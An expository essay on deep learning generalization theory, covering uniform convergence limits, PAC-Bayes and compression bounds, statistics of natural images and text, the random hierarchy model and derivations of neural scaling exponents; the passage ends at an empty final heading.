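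The example is set up to favour uniform convergence. The distribution is fixed and known, and a straight boundary separates the classes. The hypothesis class contains only classifiers that the algorithm would learn from typical samples, all with true error below ε. The failure therefore comes from requiring every hypothesis in the class to have training error close to its true error on the same sample, not from an adversarial distribution. This does not contradict Vapnik's theorem on minimising training error, because this learner selects one specific classifier from the many that fit.

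The linear example has artificial features, notably a signal that weakens as the sample grows and more noise coordinates than examples. Nagarajan and Kolter avoid both in a second proof, for an infinitely wide network with a frozen hidden layer. They then tested an ordinary network on two classes of points, one spread uniformly over a 1,000-dimensional sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. The network had 100,000 hidden units and trained on 4,096 to 65,536 examples. At the largest sample size, its test error was 5.6%. They also moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. This new training set was as probable as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. By the same argument as before, a uniform convergence bound for this network must be at least about 0.94.

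Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. The boundary bulges around each training point far enough to take in the neighbouring part of the other sphere, while elsewhere it tends to run between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations in regions of low probability. Those fluctuations add to the complexity measured by uniform convergence bounds, although they hardly affect test error. Their explanation remains a conjecture for networks trained on photographs.

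The theorem also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error and true error can differ in either direction. In the example, the classifier has high error on S′ but low true error, a gap that would do no harm in practice. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far true error can exceed training error, holds trivially there because every classifier in the class has a true error below ε. But that argument assumes the low true error it is supposed to explain. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no existing technique that was purely one-sided.

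### Guarantees that vary with the dataset

A held-out test set gives a guarantee without either difficulty. Suppose someone trains a network without using 10,000 test images and then measures its error on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln 20 / 20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, with probability at least 95%. This bound holds for every distribution, and it requires no maximum over hypotheses because the test involves only one. Kawaguchi and colleagues derive guarantees of this kind from validation data and describe them as numerically tight.

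The second premise therefore needs a qualification, because a guarantee can hold for every distribution without being pessimistic. It becomes pessimistic when it must also give the same figure for every distribution. A test-set guarantee correctly gives a low error for the network trained on true labels and about 90% for the one trained on random labels, but it does not explain the difference.

Other bounds vary with the dataset but use only the training data. The proof for a finite class divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the hypotheses. We can instead assign each hypothesis h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of P(h)δ. This gives the description-length bound that Goldblum and colleagues used, but with ln(1/P(h)) replacing the description-length term. Hypotheses with larger weights get tighter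 bounds, and the two bounds coincide if each extra bit of description halves the weight. The bound is valid even if the weights don't reflect anything true about the world, though a bad choice of weights makes it looser.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the description-length formula bounds the gap below 0.1 only if the trained network has a description of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorized them needs at least roughly that many, and for 166,000 bits the formula gives a bound of 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

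PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea from one hypothesis to a distribution Q over hypotheses. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. If many nearby parameter settings work equally well, Q can cover them all, and the divergence is smaller than it would be if Q specified the parameters precisely.

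*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reviews the results. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for networks trained on MNIST and a vacuous one for networks trained on a noisy version of the data. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and co-authors, including Wilson, proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Counting all possible settings of a million-parameter network gave a bound of 1,500%.

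Many of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomized version of the trained network, and Nagarajan and Kolter object that such bounds don't explain the original. In their linear example, deleting the noise weights produces a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but their theorem shows that uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier. They also argue that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in this example. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. That makes the guarantees useful, but they still don't explain the uncompressed network.

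### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so a bound that assumes independent examples has to treat each document as one example. Modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. In 2024, Lotfi and co-authors still obtained non-vacuous document-level bounds, but only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their performance. They later treated each token as a data point instead.

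Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level approach. Their bound concerns a version of the model that stores each parameter in b bits and mixes its predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. With N parameters, D training tokens and V possible tokens, its expected loss is at most

training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap,

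where C is approximately (N/D) b ln 2. Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantization gap is the loss added by storing the parameters less precisely. The term √(2C) is the cost of mixing in the guesses.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The four terms added to the training loss are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), or 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, so the guarantee is about 3.8. A loss of 3.8 is equivalent to an even choice among about 45 tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for blind guessing.

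The calculation allots b bits to every parameter, which amounts to counting all possible networks of that size, as the finite-class bound does. The result can cover every network in the class and still be useful because there are 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks had at least 24 parameters per image. The training loss, its variation and the quantization gap come from the data. In the Pythia family of language models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the variation and the quantization gap shrink as models grow, so the bound becomes tighter.

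The guarantee averages over new draws of the next token in contexts taken from the training text, so it does not directly limit the loss on new documents. The figure of 1.8 is an illustration with typical values, not a measurement on a particular model.

### Restricting the worst case to the training path

Some theorists keep a worst case over hypotheses but take it only over the parameter settings that training passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give a common template for this work. With n examples, the largest gap along the path is at most roughly

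√((complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The complexity term describes the geometry of the path, in one version by its fractal dimension. Another version connects the visited points with the shortest network of links and sums the lengths of the links, each raised to a power, so tightly clustered points add little to the total. The second term measures how much information the path contains about the training sample. It would be large in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, because the learned weights contain the sample's noise.

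Leroux and colleagues describe this second term as essentially intractable for common training algorithms. A 2026 result by Mario Tuci and co-authors removes it by assuming that the path is stable, meaning that replacing a few training examples changes the losses along it only slightly. But the stability constant must hold for all datasets, including randomly labelled ones, so Zhang and colleagues' criticism of uniform stability applies here too. Only the geometric term can then distinguish true labels from random ones. The survey compares the bounds' terms and assumptions but gives no numerical values for real networks, so it does not show that these bounds are tighter than the compression bounds.

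### Soft preferences

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a formal measure by which such large networks count as simple. Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure, and that the necessary theory is decades old. He thinks the mistake was to treat inductive bias as a restriction on the hypothesis class. A learner can instead have a "soft" bias, meaning that it uses a very flexible class but prefers some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well.

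Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial of degree 150. The learner minimises the error on the data plus a penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. The learner chooses approximately a line if the data lie on one, but it can still fit every point if the data are pure noise. It does well on structured data, even though counting the available functions would suggest that it must overfit. Wilson also reproduces the experiment on partially random labels with a Gaussian process, which is a classical statistical model and not a neural network. It fits all the CIFAR-10 labels, including the wrong ones, and its test error rises gradually as more labels are altered.

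These examples strongly suggest that fitting noise and generalizing from structured data are compatible, and that neither is unique to deep learning. They do not show that the old theory predicted the success of deep networks. One evaluates a compression bound by training a network, then measuring its training error and compressed size. The bound limits that network's true error, but it does not predict that training on photographs will produce a network that both fits the data and compresses well.

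Wilson's explanation is that large networks and real data both favour low Kolmogorov complexity. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained in the usual way, which suggests that the bias does not come mainly from the training algorithm. He says it is an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

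Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, is more dismissive, calling compression and PAC-Bayes techniques "oversold" and arguing that researchers should explain observed phenomena instead of competing over bounds. The post offers little evidence, as he acknowledged in the comments, and it predates the language-model results. One commenter, Ege Erdil, proposed a more useful standard, which is that a theory should make concrete predictions about cases not yet observed. Some theories do predict a network's average error from statistics of its data, but they require a description of the regularities in images and text, which none of these bounds supplies.

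## Regularities measured in images and text

Researchers have measured several ways in which photographs and texts differ from arbitrary data. For images, they have mainly measured how strongly the brightness of one pixel depends on that of another. For text, they have mainly measured how often words recur and how predictable the next word becomes given the words before it. These measurements bear directly on the premise that natural data are not a worst case for learning, but a network may not use the regularities that researchers have measured.

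### Photographs at every scale

In the 1990s, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek analysed photographs taken in the woods of a New Jersey state park. The photographs showed mostly trees, rocks and a stream. Each had 256 by 256 pixels and covered 15 degrees of the visual field. For each pixel, Ruderman and Bialek recorded the contrast, which is the logarithm of its brightness relative to a reference level that makes the average contrast zero. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, by the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025), describes the work in detail.

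One can write any image as a sum of light-and-dark waves. Waves of low spatial frequency k describe broad areas, and waves of high frequency describe fine detail. The power spectrum S(k) gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. For the woodland photographs it was

S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19,

where the constant A reflects the overall contrast. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the power by 2^1.81, or about 3.5. In an image made of independent random pixels, the power would be the same at every frequency.

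Each octave (a band from some frequency to twice that frequency) contains four times as many distinct waves as the octave below it. With this exponent, each wave has about 3.5 times less power than a wave one octave lower, so the octave as a whole contributes about 14% more variance than the one below. Coarse and fine structure therefore contribute almost equally to the variance.

Ruderman and Bialek also tested scale invariance directly. They replaced each block of N by N pixels with its average, for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32, which is roughly like zooming out. After they rescaled the results to the same variance, the distribution of contrast had the same shape for every N. It also had fat tails, meaning extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. If the pixels were independent, the average of 1,024 of them would be very nearly Gaussian, so the dependence between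 pixels must extend over long distances.

The tails also reflect sparsity. A filter that compares neighbouring pixels returns values near zero over most of a photograph and a few large values where the brightness changes sharply. Ruderman and Bialek found that no local linear filtering made their images Gaussian, but that rescaling the output according to the surrounding contrast, a simple form of "gain control", made its distribution nearly Gaussian.

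Ruderman later made each pixel in the images black or white, depending on whether its contrast was above or below zero. This discarded nearly all the brightness information, yet η changed only from 0.19 to 0.20. He did not expect scaling to survive every recoding. Randomly reassigning brightness values would destroy it, because similar values would not stay similar.

### Objects that hide one another

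Ruderman explained the scaling with a model in which flat shapes fall at random places on an infinite floor, and later shapes hide parts of earlier ones. Each shape has a random size and a single random shade of grey. Seen from above, two points have the same brightness if they lie on the same shape, and unrelated brightness otherwise. The correlation between points at distance x is therefore proportional to P_same(x), the probability that they lie on the same shape.

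To find this probability, we can search downward from the top of the pile for the first shape that covers at least one of the two points. If it covers both, they belong to the same object. If it covers only one, they do not. Hence

P_same(x) = p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x)),

where p₁ is the probability that a randomly dropped shape covers exactly one of the points and p₂ the probability that it covers both. Ruderman showed that P_same follows a power law when the sizes of the shapes do. A correlation proportional to x^(−η) corresponds to the observed spectrum, and with η = 0.19, doubling the distance between two points lowers the probability that they share an object by about 12%. In photographs, the apparent size of an object depends on both its real size and its distance from the camera.

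Researchers call this the dead leaves model. According to *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010), it reproduces the power spectrum of natural images and the joint distribution of brightness for pairs of pixels. Researchers disagree about which part of the model matters. Ruderman rejected an older explanation based on sharp edges and credited the distribution of object sizes instead. A 2001 reply, *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, defends the edge explanation and argues that many size distributions would work. On a logarithmic plot, the spectrum of a single uniform region has a slope of 0 at some frequencies and −3 at others, and the slope for the whole image is a weighted mean over its regions. A slope of −1.81 would need a weight of about 60% on the regions with slope −3, which size distributions other than a power law can also produce. On either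 account, the regularity comes from coherent objects that partly hide one another.

### How many dimensions images have

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, but its pixels depend on one another, so far fewer numbers might be enough. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of variables needed to describe them.

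Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number from the distances between images. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the number of points in it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. The rate at which neighbours accumulate therefore reveals d. If T_j is the distance from an image to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

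d = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(T_k / T_j) ]^(−1),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to k − 1. Pope and colleagues combined these local estimates by averaging their inverses, and obtained the following values for different numbers of neighbours k.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
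| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Even the highest estimate for ImageNet is about 3,500 times smaller than the number of pixel values. The exact figures are much less certain, since most nearly double between k = 3 and k = 20. CelebA ranks below CIFAR-100 at k = 3 and above it at k = 20, although Pope and colleagues describe the ranking of the datasets as independent of k.

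To check the method, they used BigGAN, a network that generates images from a list of 128 random numbers. They fixed all but ten of these numbers and generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, so the dimension of the collection could not exceed ten. The estimates converged to about ten.

Pope and colleagues then tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They generated pictures of basenjis and beagles, using 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers to control the intrinsic dimension, and trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to tell the breeds apart. Data of higher intrinsic dimension required more examples to reach the same test error. When they kept the intrinsic dimension at 128 and enlarged the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels on a side, the number of examples required hardly changed. On pairs of classes from four real datasets, those with higher estimated dimension were mostly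 harder to learn, but some error curves crossed when there were few examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer in difficulty than their estimated dimensions suggested. They conclude that intrinsic dimension matters but is not the only relevant property of real data.

None of this establishes that photographs lie on a manifold, a hypothesis that Pope and colleagues call controversial. Its supporters point out that small changes of contrast or brightness connect each image to many similar ones, and that random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture, but both observations would also fit a more irregular set. The estimator assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with roughly constant density in small neighbourhoods, and it returns a number even when they don't. For some images, other estimators gave results that Pope and colleagues considered unreasonable, so the choice of method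 affects the answer.

The dimension can also depend on the scale of measurement. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives the example of points on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, with a little noise in every direction. The points fill three dimensions at distances smaller than the noise, but form a two-dimensional sheet at larger distances. Sensor noise in photographs could inflate a dimension estimate in the same way. The evidence strongly supports the claim that images occupy a tiny and highly structured part of pixel space, but it doesn't support any particular number of dimensions.

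### Three laws of text

The best-known regularity of text is Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to k^(−α), with α close to 1. The tenth most common word is therefore about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in the first t words of a text grows roughly as t^β, with β below 1. If β is 0.8, a text ten times as long has about 6.3 times as many distinct words.

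*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) proves results that connect these laws. The intuition for the first step is that, in a text of t words, the word of rank k should occur about t·k^(−α) times. Most of the words that have appeared are those with an expected count of at least 1, which are the words of rank up to t^(1/α). Vocabulary therefore grows with exponent β = 1/α. The derivation requires α > 1, because otherwise the frequencies of an unlimited vocabulary would have an infinite sum.

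Real text fits this relation only approximately. Simple estimates for texts about the length of a novel give α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 0.8, but the relation would require α = 1.25 for β = 0.8. Words also occur in bursts, so a word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again soon. Dębowski's lower bound on vocabulary growth allows for some dependence of this kind, but the bound weakens as the dependence grows.

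Hilberg's hypothesis concerns the entropy of text, which is the average number of bits needed to specify it. Let H(t) be the entropy of the first t words and h the number of bits per word in the long run. The hypothesis states that

H(t) − ht grows roughly as t^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The left side is the extra prediction loss from regularities in the text that a reader has not yet learned. The loss per word falls as t^(β−1), so with β = 0.8, ten times as much text reduces it to about 63% of what it was. There is always more to learn, but each further reduction takes much more text.

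Hilberg based his original estimate of β = 0.5 on little evidence, from passages of at most 100 symbols. More recent estimates, made with a compression program on collections of up to a billion words, are about 0.8 and differ little between languages or writing systems. These estimates depend on how well the program compresses text, and no program is known to reach the true entropy.

Zipf's and Heaps' laws do not imply Hilberg's hypothesis. Words drawn independently from a Zipf distribution obey the first two laws, but their entropy is exactly ht, so the extra term is zero. Dębowski connects the laws to the hypothesis with an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. It has an infinite list of facts, each a bit fixed in advance by a coin flip. Each token names one fact, drawn independently according to Zipf's law, and gives its value. The first mention of a fact supplies one new bit,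 and later mentions only repeat it. The extra entropy after t tokens is therefore the number of distinct facts mentioned, which grows as t^β by Heaps' law.

Dębowski proves a more general version as a lower bound for sources that decompose into references and independent facts in this way. He regards the decomposition as an idealization of language. The facts might be knowledge about the world that texts mention repeatedly, or merely the arbitrary spellings of words, which a reader has to learn once. The three laws therefore show that text has a long tail of reusable information, but not whether that information is about meaning. He also derives limits on how fast a language model's loss can fall with more data, and later work compares these limits with measured learning curves.

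### Which regularities networks use

These measurements describe only the inputs. Randomizing the labels, as Zhang and colleagues did, does not change the power spectrum or intrinsic dimension of the images. Regularities in the inputs therefore cannot explain generalization unless the labels are related to the inputs in a learnable way.

Some regularities also fail to distinguish photographs from noise. Batterman and Woodward rely on a study by Noam Levi and Yaron Oz, who computed the covariance matrix of the pixels in several standard datasets. The matrix's eigenvalues, called its spectrum, give the variance of the data along different directions. After the first ten or so, the ith largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to i^(−1−α), with α at most 1/2 for every real dataset, while uncorrelated Gaussian noise had a flat spectrum. But Levi and Oz also generated correlated Gaussian data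 with the same spectrum as the real data, and means and covariances describe Gaussian data completely. The spectrum therefore does not support Batterman and Woodward's suggestion that classification needs statistics beyond means and covariances. For the same reason, the woodland exponent of 0.19 is not evidence of non-Gaussian structure, although they suggest it is. The fat tails are evidence of such structure.

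Batterman and Woodward, working with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, reduced the MNIST digits to black and white and calculated, for each digit, how often two pixels at a given separation are both white. They then added a third pixel at a fixed offset. The plots for three pixels separated sevens from fours, for instance, more clearly than the plots for two. This suggests that higher-order correlations contain useful information about the classes, but they did not measure how accurately a classifier could use that information, and the result does not show that networks use it.

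A 2023 paper by Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt proposes that neural networks learn simple statistics first. Its simplest example is a linear classifier that learns to separate points in two rectangles. Early in training, the classifier's boundary depends only on the difference between the average positions of the two classes. The boundary then rotates to account for their variances and covariances. Third-order statistics contribute nothing here because the rectangles are symmetric, but fourth-order statistics later bring the boundary closer to the best one. The boundary remains a straight line throughout, so the classifier uses more complex statistics without computing a more complex kind of function.

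Refinetti and her co-authors also trained several kinds of network on "clones" of CIFAR-10. The clones had the same means and covariances as the real images, and successive versions matched more of the higher-order statistics. If a network trained on a clone performs as well on real images as one trained on the real images, the second network has gained nothing from the statistics that the clone lacks. Batterman and Woodward say the results support the proposed order of learning but call them "somewhat preliminary".

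Tables usually lack the smooth regions and local correlations of photographs, so networks should do worse on them if these properties matter. Batterman and Woodward cite comparisons in which methods based on decision trees outperform deep networks on tables, which supports their view. But Goldblum and colleagues found that a network designed for photographs still predicted well from tables packed into artificial images. Local smoothness therefore helps networks learn but is not necessary.

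### Restricting functions or distributions

Batterman and Woodward use this evidence to argue that classical learning theory is wrong about the source of generalization. The first version of *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* bluntly states that the theory assumes overfitting can be prevented only by restricting the class of functions, and places no restriction on the probability distribution. The later version limits the criticism to classical, Vapnik-style theory as applied to deep networks, and allows that other approaches may give better bounds.

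A referee objected that one can redescribe the relevant properties of data as restrictions on functions. If training favours functions with small coefficients, which change slowly as the input changes, and such functions suit photographs, one might say that training has reduced the effective function class. Batterman and Woodward reply that a network has the same preference when its labels are random, and presumably finds the smoothest function that fits them, but this function is still complicated and does not generalize, so the preference works only if the data suit it. They also mention a property of the data that is hard to redescribe in this way. Few images are ambiguous between, say, a cat and a dog, so few examples lie close to the boundary between the classes.

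The reply shows that the data matter. It also leads Batterman and Woodward to reject any ranking of hypotheses by simplicity meant to suit every subject. In their view, a preference for smooth functions succeeds on photographs because photographs are smooth within objects. This view conflicts with the hope that a single preference for short programs explains success across many kinds of data.

The broader criticism is only partly right. Restricting the distribution would not have fixed the guarantee in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, and compression bounds can be informative without such a restriction.

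A further objection is that a list of statistics is not an explanation. Batterman and Woodward's comparison of networks to composite materials shows what is missing. In a block made of equal layers of two materials, one of which conducts heat 100 times as well as the other, the effective conductivity along the layers is the ordinary average, 50.5 times that of the poorer conductor. Across the layers it is the harmonic average, about 2 times that of the poorer conductor. The proportions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the arrangement, and a physicist who knows the arrangement can calculate the result.

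Batterman and Woodward offer no such calculation for networks. They propose that networks find correlations among many pixels, but they do not identify which correlations a network would use or how much each would reduce its error. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form about 80 million triples. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about theory but concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". To explain why networks generalize, a theory would have to derive a testable error rate from a few measured properties of the data.

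## Predicting learning curves from the statistics of data

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. For images and text, the error is often roughly proportional to P^(−α) over a wide range of P, the number of training examples. Researchers call such relations neural scaling laws. The exponent α measures how quickly a model improves with more data, and it differs between datasets. Distribution-free bounds cannot explain this difference, because they shrink at the same rate whatever the data. If regularities in images or text explain why networks generalize, researchers should be able to calculate α by measuring those regularities.

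### The curse of dimensionality

Weak assumptions about the target function guarantee only a very small α when the inputs have many dimensions. Suppose a learner must estimate a function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. It knows only that the function is minimally smooth, meaning that the function's values at two inputs never differ by more than the distance between them. If the learner predicts the value at a new input by copying the nearest training example, its error is at most the distance to that example. When P examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, neighbours are about P^(−1/d) apart, so α is 1/d. Favero (2025) explains in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that this assumption alone does not permit a better rate in the worst case over all such functions.

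Reaching an error of 0.1 therefore takes about 10^d examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the learner would need about 10^3,072 images. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image collections are far lower, but even 30 dimensions would require about 10^30 examples, and halving the error would multiply that number by about a billion. Researchers call this exponential growth with dimension the curse of dimensionality.

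Stronger assumptions help, but most do not help enough. If the function has k well-behaved derivatives, the error falls as P^(−k/d). With d = 3,072 dimensions and P = 50,000 examples, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 650 derivatives, and Favero considers it implausible that smoothness would grow in proportion to the dimension. Kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, can also exploit smoothness and low intrinsic dimension, but they often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks. These two properties therefore cannot fully explain why deep networks perform well.

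Symmetry is another candidate. A cat is still a cat when its image shifts by a few pixels, and building such an invariance into a learner can divide the number of examples it needs by up to the number of transformations. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 possible shifts, so shift invariance would reduce 10^30 examples only to about 10^27. Favero notes that invariance to small local deformations can help much more.

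If the target is also local, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each depend on one small patch of the image, a suitable network learns at a rate that depends on the size of the patch, not the size of the image. Favero proves this for very wide convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. But a sum over patches cannot represent cases where the meaning of one patch depends on another far away.

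### Functions built from small parts

A function can depend on all its inputs and still be made of small parts. Favero gives the example

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)),

in which each component takes only two inputs. The computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and his co-workers call this property compositional sparsity, and regard it as the main reason why depth is useful.

Suppose that every variable and every intermediate result can take ten values. A table for an arbitrary function of eight variables has 10⁸ entries. A tree of seven two-variable functions needs seven tables of 100 entries each, or 700 entries in total. For 1,024 variables, the tree needs 102,300 entries, while the single table needs 10^1,024. In 2017, Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Qianli Liao and Poggio showed that deep networks can represent functions with this tree structure using exponentially fewer parameters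 than shallow networks.

Training may not find a compact representation even when one exists. Favero studied deep convolutional networks in the "lazy" regime, where the parameters barely move from their random starting values and the network in effect combines a fixed set of features. The number of examples needed grew exponentially with the size of the input, even when a network of the same design had generated the targets. A theory of learning therefore has to specify how a learner can tell from the parts of an input what they contribute to the whole.

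### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial classification task for studying this problem, called the random hierarchy model. Each input is a string of symbols generated from its class label by L rounds of substitution. The first round replaces the label with one of m alternative strings of s symbols, and each later round replaces every symbol in the same way. Similarly, a picture might consist of a face, a body and a background, where the face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and these consist of edges. The substitution rules are drawn at random once and then fixed. No string can stand for two different symbols, so the input always determines the label. Alternatives that stand for the same higher-level symbol are called synonyms.

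In one example, there are eight classes, three levels, eight symbols at each level, and eight synonyms for each symbol, and each synonym is a pair of symbols. Each input then has 2³ = 8 symbols. Because the eight symbols have eight synonyms each, all 64 possible pairs are used, and every one of the 8⁸ strings (about 16.8 million) is a valid input. The inputs alone are therefore indistinguishable from random strings, and all the structure is in how the labels depend on them. Changing a single symbol can change the label, so the target is not smooth.

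Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy has levels. They counted the task as learned once the test error was below a tenth of the error of random guessing. Across many settings, this took about

P* = n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In the small case this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in 4,096 of the possible inputs. Doubling the length of the input adds one level, which raises P* eightfold to 32,768 but squares the number of possible inputs. The number of examples therefore grows as a power of the input length and not exponentially.

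The formula follows from comparing a signal with sampling noise. For one class and one pair of neighbouring input positions, three successive choices among eight synonyms determine which pair of symbols appears. This gives 512 routes to 64 possible pairs, an average of eight per pair. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from eight by about √8, or 35%. Some pairs are therefore more common in one class than in another, but pairs that are synonyms of each other are equally common within any one class. A learner can use these frequencies to work out which pairs are synonyms.

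A training set gives only approximate frequencies. With P examples, a given pair appears at a given position in a given class about P/512 times, and chance variation is about the square root of that count. The relative noise falls to the level of the signal when P/512 reaches eight, at P = 4,096. In general, the condition is P/(n_c m v) = m^L/(m v), where v is the number of symbols at each level. P* does not depend on v, because v cancels.

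Once a network treats synonyms alike, it can in effect replace each pair of symbols with one higher-level symbol, which halves the length of the input, and then repeat the process. To test whether trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the activity of each layer changed. From the second layer on, sensitivity to swaps at the lowest level fell sharply at around P* training examples. The higher the level of the swap, the later the layer where insensitivity to it appeared. They also showed that a single step of gradient descent can produce this insensitivity at the same sample size in a simplified two-layer network that sees only one pair.

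Two-layer networks did far worse. They needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs just to reduce their error to 70% of the error from guessing. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even though their architecture matched the hierarchy.

A further experiment shows that hierarchy alone does not make a task learnable, even for deep networks that learn features. Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules under which every pair is equally common in every class, so no part of the input alone gives any information about the label. Networks of the right depth did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest task of this kind is parity, which is deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is compositionally sparse, since a tree of two-input functions computes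 it, but gradient-based training cannot learn it efficiently. So compositional sparsity explains learning only when the parts also correlate with the label.

For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples if we assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but it is weak evidence because nobody measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs. With four levels, the same range of synonyms would give about 6,000 to 500,000 examples. The model also omits noise, ambiguity and differences in how common the synonyms are. It demonstrates a way to escape the curse of dimensionality, but predictions about natural data require quantities that can be measured in that data.

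### From correlations to a scaling exponent

Text has such quantities. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) apply the same comparison of signal and noise to language models. They assume the model is large enough and trained well enough that only the amount of text limits its performance. Their derivation has three steps.

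The first step concerns how far back in the text a model can usefully look. For two tokens μ and ν at a distance of n, the correlation is

C_μν(n) = Pr(μ, then ν after n tokens) − Pr(μ) Pr(ν).

These numbers form a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Its largest singular value measures the strongest statistical dependence at distance n. In real text this strength falls approximately as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the exponent in Heaps' law.) A sample of P tokens gives an estimate of the matrix with random errors of about 1/√P, so dependence at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) exceeds a multiple of 1/√P. Solving for n gives the longest usable context,

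n*(P) ∝ P^(1/2β).

The second step concerns how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor with that context can achieve. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit H_∞ as a power law,

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ),

which is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis.

In the third step, they assume that a model quickly learns to make good use of any context within its reach. Its loss is then close to H_n at n = n*(P). Substituting the first result into the second gives

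loss − H_∞ ∝ (P^(1/2β))^(−γ) = P^(−γ/2β).

The predicted exponent α is therefore γ/2β, and it depends only on the text.

The assumption in the third step can fail. If the loss from making poor use of the available context falls as P^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/2β. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count short word sequences to learn slowly within the context, and hence to have a smaller exponent. They estimated δ for a transformer trained on one of their datasets, at each context length up to 12 tokens, and every estimate exceeded γ/2β.

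### Comparison with trained transformers

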